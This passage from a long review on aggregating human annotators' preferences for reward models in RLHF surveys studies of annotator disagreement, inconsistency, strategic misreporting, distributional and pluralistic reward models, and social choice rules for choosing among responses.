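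The close match between training on all labels and training on one random label per pair also fits the theory, because both have the same target. Training only on unanimous pairs has a different target, since it excludes the pairs that people dispute. Accuracy may not reveal that difference, because it depends only on which reply gets the higher reward, not by how much. Nie and colleagues also warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement than judgements of engagement do.

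Within the same project, the choice of conversations made a much bigger difference. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of preferences in September's batch but only 57.2% in October's. Adding the October data to its training raised the October figure to 72.1%. The annotation guidelines had stayed nearly constant, so changes in the conversations and replies probably caused the drop.

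### Same decisions, different confidence

Majority labels can change a model's confidence without changing many of its decisions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half the posts. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

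The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned the majority label. The second learned the share of annotators who chose each label, so a two-to-one split became 67% and 33%. The third learned to predict each of 106 annotators' labels separately and then averaged the predictions.

| Trained on | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Average confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive |
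|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Individual annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to training can recover what the majority vote discards, and that the remedy has to come earlier, in the design of the annotation. The accuracy figures support this only weakly, because they measure agreement with the majority label. When three annotators split two to one, one chosen at random matches the majority only 67% of the time, so a classifier that reproduced the full range of opinion would also score badly.

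The classifier trained on majority labels was wrong about as often as the one trained on proportions, but it was more confident in its errors. Reward models should show the same effect, since majority labels widen the fitted reward gap between two responses without changing which one scores higher. A policy trained on the wider gap will favour the higher-scoring response more strongly.

HateXplain's annotators seem to have disagreed because they applied different thresholds for the labels, not simply because they were careless. They also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and those who chose different labels highlighted much the same words. With three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers couldn't tell whether the different thresholds followed cultural differences.

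### How developers choose annotators and what they disclose

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It screened them with a test that measured, among other things, how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without the test. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, against 73% for the screened contractors, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly. The screening therefore made little visible difference to the overall preference for InstructGPT, though it might have mattered more on sensitive prompts. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers themselves agreed only 73% of the time, so disagreement at that level is not a sign of poor contractors.

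Later disclosures are often less detailed. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents behind six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. For the first version of Claude, the main sources were two 2022 Anthropic papers by Bai and colleagues, one on learning from human feedback and the other on constitutional AI. Across the six families, developers mostly explained what annotators had to do. They said much less about how they selected and trained annotators, or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. They also rarely said which goal should take priority when helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness conflict.

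Chalkidis argues that the choice of goals and data determines the result far more than the optimisation algorithm does. The documents can't establish this, because they describe what developers did but don't test alternatives. The large gap between DPO and GRPO in Ali and colleagues' study is also a reason to be cautious about the claim.

In Meta's March 2026 account of its character chatbot, trained annotators either judge the last reply in a recorded conversation or chat with a character and judge each reply as it comes. Besides ranking replies, they flag needless refusals and repetitive phrasing, and sometimes rewrite poor replies. The engineers filter out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to reward those features. For image generation, they keep only examples on which several reviewers agree, so they handle some disagreement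 before training any reward model on the data.

Researchers can study these choices only if a dataset records who made each judgement and includes several people's judgements of the same item. PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, records who took part, but Jha points out that each conversation has only one participant. Researchers therefore can't compare two people's judgements of the same answer. The Community Alignment dataset from Zhang and colleagues meets both conditions for part of its data. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, contains only combined scores, without the annotators' identities, so a developer who trains on it has to accept the way its publisher combined the individual scores.

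## Does the way of asking shape the answers?

Every aggregation rule takes for granted that annotators have preferences to combine. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check this first, because people often answer questions on which they have no view. They sort annotators' answers into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes.** The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires an answer.
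- **Constructed preferences.** The annotator forms a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, and might form a different one tomorrow.
- **Measurement artefacts.** The answer comes from a faulty task or a lapse in attention, such as a high score for a reply that only repeats the prompt.
- **Genuine preferences.** The annotator would give the same answer later, or to a reworded question.

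These categories come from decades of survey research and psychology. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often build a preference while answering instead of retrieving one from memory. One sign of this is a preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher score.

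Ghafouri and colleagues suggest telling the four kinds apart by repeating questions after a delay, rewording them, swapping the order of the responses, and checking whether answers to related questions are consistent. Repeating about 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost. None of these checks can identify an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" when the developers meant "informative", because that person's answers are consistent.

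### How often annotators contradict themselves

In PRISM, a public dataset of scored conversations, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical items. In 136 of them, the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. That count overstates the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 cases involved identical responses, and people may reasonably score different responses differently.

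Of the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified cases partly by their own view of whether anyone could hold a preference about the content, so their finding that inconsistent scores for greetings are always non-attitudes follows partly from that view.

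A test of wording used three pairs of prompts from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts are. The prompts in each pair were meant to be equivalent, but in 16.7% of cases the same person's ratings of the two differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but it is hard to find a value system that explains this person's two ratings.

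People may also be poor at explaining their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 annotators to pick the better of two responses and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and the annotators didn't object in 91% of these trials. One participant praised the accuracy of a swapped answer that called Lucifer a planet. The study is better evidence about justifications than about choices, because Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again.

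### Weak preferences or none?

An annotator who picks A 75% of the time may have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right reading of constructed preferences. They object to applying it to people with no preference, or to choices that vary with something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses.

Repeating a question once doesn't show whether people lean towards one side on every pair or have firm preferences on some pairs and guess on the rest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. If everyone had an 80–20 preference on every pair, they would agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. But the figure would also be 68% if 36% of the choices were firm and the other 64% were coin tosses. Few annotators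 would put up with being asked ten times, but doing so would separate the two cases, since people would answer the same way every time on about 11% of pairs in the first and 36% in the second.

How strongly people said they preferred an option partly predicted whether they would choose it again. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better", but only 59% of those they had called "slightly better", so the researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" choices.

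If the same share of labels on every pair is decided by coin toss, every Borda score moves towards one half by the same proportion. This shrinks the reward gaps but doesn't change the ranking that standard training converges to. An experiment by Wu is consistent with this. Reversing 10% of a dataset's labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, while reversing a sixth of them halved the smaller model's average reward gap. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest 30%.

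Coin tosses concentrated on particular pairs can change the ranking. Suppose that 80% of annotators in the running example have no view on B against C and toss a coin. B then wins 60% of its comparisons with C instead of all of them, so its Borda score falls from 0.725 to 0.525 and A comes first with 0.55. If developers remove the coin tosses, B wins all its remaining comparisons with C and comes first again. The tosses aren't preferences, but removing them lets a fifth of the annotators decide between B and C for everyone.

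### Filtering is a way of weighting votes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from the PluriHarms data changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The majority labels came from simulated panels of five people. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 17 prompts whose label changed when the panels contained only the more consistent annotators, and 11 when they contained only the others, but they don't explain how these counts produce the 18.6%.

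For this test, the researchers also measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm with how much they varied within random groups of prompts that the same person had rated. Someone who gives 10 to a worried question about self-harm and 95 to a request for methods therefore tends to look less consistent than someone who gives both 90. The measure may partly favour people who judge by topic, which could help explain why the more consistent annotators were also stricter.

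A filter that removes annotators on one side more often than the other can reverse a vote. Suppose 60 annotators call a prompt harmless and 40 call it harmful, and the filter keeps half of the first group and 90% of the second. The vote changes from 60–40 for harmless to 36–30 for harmful, although no annotator changed their answer. Filtering is therefore an aggregation choice that gives each annotator a weight of one or zero. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest a gentler version that multiplies each annotator's loss by a reliability score. They leave open whether either version produces better reward models.

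### Scores, comparisons and forced choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected human judgements of the same responses both as scores from 1 to 7 and as direct comparisons that allowed a tie. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners for only 14% of all pairs, but that was about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. Some of that difference is ordinary disagreement between people, which is also common within a single format.

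The format people used to evaluate the results also mattered. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained model improved it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests in the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

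Later work on aesthetic judgements suggests one reason to prefer comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators agreed more closely with the group's ranking when they compared pairs than when they gave scores from 1 to 5. They used the scale very differently, with one annotator giving a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time and another 81%. Comparisons remove such differences, but they also remove any record of whether both responses were good or both were bad. (Even within one format, details matter, as Ali and colleagues found when they merged points on a rating scale.)

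*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies that missing information. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority acceptance. In their opening example, both 1957 and 1963 are acceptable dates for Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. Chua and colleagues argue that forcing a choice between two such answers makes one the winner even when people don't favor either.

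Their data support this only in part, because they didn't run a forced-choice version for comparison. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses approved by a majority. The 79% figure therefore shows that people accept a lot of answers, but it is weak evidence about whether those answers reflect distinct cultural views.

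Forcing people to choose between two answers they like equally does harm when they break ties in a consistent way. If they pick at random, the votes split evenly and the answers get equal rewards. But suppose 60% pick the longer answer because they have to pick something. The fitted reward gap is then 0.41, and with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 58. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), human preference datasets rarely let annotators say that neither response is better. When Bansal and colleagues allowed that option, annotators chose it in 31% of comparisons.

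### Teaching annotators to fit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer to fit the assumed model, whereas most researchers change the model to fit people. They used the delivery game in which Knox and colleagues had compared summed reward with regret. They taught every participant the game's payoffs, so differences between the randomly assigned groups should reflect how people turned those payoffs into choices.

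| What the researchers changed | Intended model | People in the group | Did answers move towards the model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each path | Summed reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to use the model | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
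| | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Summed reward | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward. In a version of the game with random teleports, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards regret, which was not the model the researchers intended.

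Developers can't display the numbers without knowing the true reward, so in practice they could use only the training and the rewording. Those groups had nine or ten people each, and in one of them the learned reward improved although the answers hadn't changed, so the results for learned rewards are probably quite noisy. A close fit to the assumed model doesn't guarantee a good target, since training people to use summed reward made their answers fit better but made the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problems with identifying rewards from summed-reward choices.

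The experiments show most clearly that a few words in the question can lead people with the same information about what is valuable to produce different data, at least on tasks with several steps.

### When annotators respond to the rule

Annotators may also change their answers depending on how they expect developers to use the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. Annotators who know the aggregation rule can also misreport to get the result they want, as A's supporters could in the running example, though this can backfire if too many people do it.

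Suppose three annotators judge every pair among four responses. Two annotators rank them A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, C, D, A. If a response gets a point for each comparison it wins, standard training ranks the responses by their total points.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| One of A's supporters misreports | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Both of A's supporters misreport | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

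B wins if everyone is honest. One of A's supporters can make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C and D to B in two of the six comparisons. If both supporters do this, C ties for first place, although all three annotators actually prefer B to C.

Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance, when voters can hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Every such rule either always picks one particular voter's favourite or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting. Some rules outside these conditions are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Majority vote is strategyproof when there are only two options. Drawing one annotator at random and using that person's favourite response is also strategyproof, and it produces the probabilities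 that the population-proportional rule aims for.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. The random draw always picks somebody's favourite, so the average utility is 0.01 instead of the compromise's 0.99.

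Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse a method designed for annotators with conflicting preferences. They show that a single dissenter can reduce average utility almost to zero by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. Pooled comparisons limit this kind of exaggeration, because one person among many can only slightly change the share of votes on each pair.

Their own method gives up exact strategyproofness and works as follows:

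1. Fit a separate reward for each annotator, as a weighted sum of known features, and estimate how uncertain each weight is.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the uncertainty.

A median is hard to manipulate by exaggerating. If three annotators' weights on a feature are 1, 2 and 9, the mean is 4 and the median is 2. If the third annotator claims a weight of 90, the mean rises to 31 but the median stays at 2. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the possible gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as each annotator supplies more comparisons, provided those comparisons cover the whole range of possible policies. The proof also requires that the policy can adjust each feature independently, which is demanding for text because a more detailed answer is usually longer.

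The method also approaches the best average utility as the number of annotators grows, but only if the median weight approaches the mean. That assumption is reasonable when preferences are spread symmetrically, but it fails when a minority has much more at stake. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units per user on average, but the median user loses 1 unit, however many users take part. The median rule would therefore teach the chatbot to leave the grant out. The low-income students couldn't change that by exaggerating how much they need the money, or even by reporting it honestly.

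## Can the choice of an aggregation rule be avoided or read off the data?

Designers might avoid picking an aggregation rule in three ways. They could preserve disagreement instead of resolving it, keep whichever model best predicts new judgements, or work out the rule from their reason for consulting annotators. Each proposal helps in some cases, but most applications still involve a choice that the judgements don't determine.

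### Learning a distribution for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and treats the utilities as bell-shaped. Another, the categorical version, predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced values. To predict a comparison, the model draws one utility for each response independently and picks the higher. In the bell-shaped version, the chance that a beats b is

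$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents hidden context, such as differences between annotators, so it doesn't necessarily shrink as labels accumulate.

Designers can use the spread to estimate how much hidden context matters. Explained variance is the share of variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured it on the dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

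| Training labels | Explained variance, bell-shaped version | Explained variance, categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a lower figure for the pooled labels, although neither had a record of which standard applied to which label. The two versions give very different figures for the same labels, so the measure is better for comparing datasets than for judging one on its own.

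The researchers also put the new models through the earlier jailbreak test.

| Model trained on the pooled labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell-shaped, scored by its average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell-shaped, scored by its 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
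| Categorical, scored by its 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new models did worse than standard training when responses were scored by their averages. The improvement came from using the 1% quantile, the value that a response exceeds in 99% of contexts. A harmful reply scores well on helpfulness and very badly on harmlessness, and a low quantile mostly reflects the lower score.

Choosing a quantile is choosing an aggregation rule. In the running example, 55% of annotators rank A over B over C and 45% rank B over C over A. To fit these votes exactly, the model has to place A above B and C 55% of the time and below them 45% of the time, with B always above C. Ranking by the 1% quantile then gives B first, C second and A last, while ranking by the median gives A first, B second and C last. The 1% quantile puts C above A, although most annotators prefer A, because the independent draws do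 not preserve the fact that A's supporters are the people who rank C last.

A low quantile isn't always the cautious choice either. In the Pell Grant example, suppose other content is worth 0 to everyone, while mentioning the grant is worth −1 to most users and 20 to the rest. The 1% quantile is then −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for other content, so the chatbot would leave the grant out.

Comparisons also don't determine the level or scale of these distributions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Neither change affects the ranking at a given quantile, but a designer who wants to reject every response below some fixed standard needs to know both the level and the scale.

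Fang and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no labels per response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good, are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of its score. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements put a response above the first and 16% above the second, then its mean and standard deviation are both about 0.5. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, which therefore also set the standard for what counted as acceptable or good.

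### Several reward models, or one for each user

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the running example, a function that ranks A over B over C with a weight of 55% and another that ranks B over C over A with a weight of 45% form a perfectly calibrated set.

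They prove that the number of reward functions needed depends on how much error designers will accept, not on the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they train the models one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four models matched the split of opinion better than any single reward function whose ranking is treated as a certain prediction. That benchmark is fairly easy to beat, because such a function predicts 100% when 70% of people prefer A, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70%.

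The functions in a calibrated set may not represent anyone's actual views, because different mixes of rankings can produce the same split on every pair. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the true mix. They also show how to remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population, though this makes the set somewhat less calibrated. Removing them may be sensible, but it means deciding which views are too extreme to count.

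Designers then have to turn the set into answers. They could train a policy on each function and sample a policy in proportion to its weight, which in the running example gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, as the population-proportional rule does. If they merge the policies' answers into a consensus, they need some way to decide what it includes. They leave more of the choice to the user if they show several answers or select the policy that fits the user's stated preference.

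Personalised reward models take this further. Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that one person rarely supplies enough data to train a separate model. Developers instead describe each user with a few numbers, such as weights on reward components shared by all users, and estimate those numbers from a handful of the user's choices. In the running example, the larger group would get A and the smaller group B, so everyone would get their first choice. When an answer affects only the person who asked for it, as with a goldfish poem or the length of a summary, personalisation removes the need for an aggregation rule.

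Giving each user a separate reward model doesn't avoid the choice when an answer affects other people. Someone who wants help with a crime will prefer the harmful reply, and the victim has no say in that user's reward model. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a system that the US federal government adopts for all its citizens, where splitting people into groups may not be feasible. They also warn that separate AI systems with different goals could come into conflict. Personalisation can also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, so even purely private answers may need limits that somebody has to set for everyone.

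Distributional alignment trains one model to vary its answers as people do. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the spread of answers to Pew Research Center survey questions. On questions left out of training, the average distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. A separate model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability, so the side effects are hard to predict.

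This approach suits questions about opinion itself, such as how Californians will vote on a ballot measure. A patient asking about a dose of medicine, though, would not want an answer drawn at random from public opinion. The designers still have to choose whose opinions to match, and Jo notes that they might prefer another ideal, such as fairness, to matching the human distribution.

Another option is to postpone the choice. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of aggregation rules. Decision-makers can compare what the policies do before committing to a definition of social welfare. They still have to choose, but this seems better than choosing a formula without seeing its effects.

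### Letting new judgements decide

Developers usually compare reward models by how well they predict judgements held out of training, but this may not be a good way to compare aggregation rules. The table compares two rankings from the running example: A, B, C (the Copeland and Kemeny order) and B, A, C (the order from standard training). The last two rows use the two sets of utilities from the earlier explanation of why comparisons can't reveal average utility.

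| Test on unlimited new judgements | A, B, C | B, A, C | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choices predicted correctly | 70% | 67% | A, B, C |
| Lowest logistic loss on individual choices | 0.586 | 0.571 | B, A, C |
| Majority choices predicted correctly | 100% | 67% | A, B, C |
| Pairs in the order of average ratings, if A's supporters like B nearly as much | 67% | 100% | B, A, C |
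| Pairs in the order of average ratings, if B's supporters like A nearly as much | 100% | 67% | A, B, C |

The first two rows disagree even though they use the same judgements. The ranking that predicts the most individual choices is by definition the one that contradicts the fewest, which is Kemeny's. Standard training minimises logistic loss, so a test based on that loss favours the ranking from standard training. A designer who picks a model by one of these tests has therefore already picked an aggregation rule.

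This also happens with real data. No reward function can correctly predict more individual choices than one that always sides with the majority. But Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues trained small sets of models that were better calibrated than such a function, and they regard accuracy as meaningless for their purpose.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on proportions and another on individual annotators. On disputed HateXplain posts that the majority called offensive, the first matched the majority 46.2% of the time and the second 24.5%. These figures can't show which classifier represents the annotators better.

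Predicting each annotator separately also leaves open how to combine the predictions. Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the probabilities, while *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that takes a vote across separate models, one for each annotator. If three models give probabilities of 90%, 40% and 40% that a post is hateful, the average is 57% and the post counts as hateful, but a vote would label it not hateful by two to one.

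*STABLEVAL* (2026) addresses a related problem. When evaluators use majority vote, rankings of AI systems can change with the choice of annotators. The method estimates each annotator's pattern of errors and the chance that each item is correct, then gives the systems partial credit. The resulting rankings were more stable on both synthetic and real data. But stability alone can't justify a rule, since a rule that ignored the annotators would be perfectly stable. The method also assumes that each item has a correct answer, which is more reasonable for arithmetic problems than for judgments of poetry.

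Held-out tests are still useful for checking whether a model has overfitted, or for comparing two models with the same target. If annotators share one reward and differ only by Bradley–Terry noise, the first three tests in the table will all favour the same ranking, given enough data.

A different kind of data can reveal a rule. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, infer a policymaker's idea of fairness from past decisions, assuming that the utilities of everyone affected are known. They consider rules of the form

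$$M_p(u) = \Big(\sum_i w_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

where u_i is person i's utility and w_i is that person's weight. With p = 1 this is average utility, as p approaches 0 it becomes a product of utilities, and as p approaches −∞ it becomes the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose an official chooses between giving two equally weighted people utilities of 4 and 1 or giving both of them 2. The two options tie at p = 0, so choosing the equal split shows that the official's p is negative.

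Pardeshi and colleagues prove that a manageable number of such decisions, even with some noise, is enough to learn a rule that predicts other decisions well. But this requires utilities that are comparable between people and a policymaker whose judgement deserves to be copied. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) raises the same inverse question about prediction systems, on the grounds that any prediction policy advances some social preferences. Learning which preferences a system advances doesn't establish whether it should advance them.

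### What are annotators for?

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that designers should first decide why annotators' judgements count. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under the evidence model, they provide information about facts or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, they have some right to decide, as representatives of the public. The choice among these models affects the rest of the process.

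| Why the judgements count | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People likely to agree with the designers | Designers' own answers; agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
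| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither of these checks | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither of these checks | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority vote when the labels concern facts. If 101 annotators are each right 55% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 84% of the time. When the labels concern a community's views, a majority label discards the disagreement that the designers want to measure.

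Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened annotators partly for agreement with them. Anthropic's early work on human feedback fits the evidence model better, because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement. Neither project was entirely consistent. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could identify speech that is sensitive for different groups, and Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers, which made their judgements less independent.

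Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question. Designers might apply their own taste to tone, consult experts about medication and sample the community's views on offensive language. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance or decline to answer, Coyne favours giving authority to a representative group.

This improves on asking which rule is best in general. It settles a good deal about recruitment and checking, but less about the rule itself. When annotators report on a shared fact and their errors are simple noise, many rules give the same result. When annotators have authority and want different things, the rules give different results, and Coyne says that choosing one takes further moral argument. Separate processes also need weights when, for example, helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. Coyne proposes asking the same question again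 about whether the weights should come from the designers, the evidence or a representative group.

### Making the rule explicit

Conitzer and colleagues want designers to choose the rule openly, with help from social choice theory. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect them to be more accurate on factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

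In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and designers combine the rankings by a stated rule and train the reward model on the result. In another, designers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then simulate ratings for a representative population and combine them. This could correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators if the predictions are good. Both proposals leave the choice of rule to the designers.

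Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to carry out such a choice once designers have made it. They assume that person n's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ_n, and that the deployed model chooses between pairs of options. If α is the difference between the features of the two options and θ is the model's own set of weights, the model's impact is

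$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\big(\sigma(\alpha^\top\theta)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big]$$

and person n's gain over a coin toss between the options is θ_n · ψ(θ). The impact summarises everything about the model that matters to anyone's welfare in this setting. Because the possible impacts form a convex set, designers can maximise a weighted total of people's gains, subject to limits on harm, by standard methods.

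In the Pell Grant example, such a limit might allow nobody to lose more than half a unit compared with leaving the grant out. The chatbot could then mention the grant only half the time, and the average gain would fall from 3.2 units per user to 1.6. The calculation shows how much the limit would reduce the average gain, but designers have to decide whether to accept that reduction.

Wojtowicz and colleagues justify weighted totals with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. According to the theorem, if society's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Accepting these conditions rules out many aggregation rules, but the theorem doesn't supply the weights, which determine the answer in the grant example.

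### Who chooses the rule?

Developers could ask the public to choose an AI's principles, but they would still need an aggregation rule. Conitzer and colleagues describe exercises by Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2024 as more principled than the ad hoc way researchers wrote the first AI constitution. In Anthropic's version, Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chooses the principles. Coyne regards this as a mixture of authority and evidence, since the group's standing comes from being representative. The group's members will disagree about principles just as annotators disagree about responses, so the organisers need a rule for turning their opinions into one document. Halpern and colleagues make the same point in their survey about constitutions in general, which move the aggregation problem from responses to principles.

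Putting the rule to a vote leads to a regress, because that vote also needs a rule for counting it. Suppose people in the running example choose between three rules and know what each would select: Copeland selects A, Borda selects B, and leaving it to the designers selects C. If people care only about results, 55% rank the rules Copeland, Borda, designers, and 45% rank them Borda, designers, Copeland. This repeats the original disagreement, so Copeland and Borda each win when used to count the vote.

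Shared axioms can sometimes stop the regress. If everyone accepts Pareto optimality, they must reject C here, which leaves the choice to the designers, because everyone prefers B to it. With only two candidates left, both ways of counting elect Copeland by 55% to 45%. The smaller group may regret accepting the axiom, so it helps if people agree on axioms before they know which side will benefit. They may also have to agree on which axioms to give up, since Arrow's theorem shows that some attractive ones conflict.

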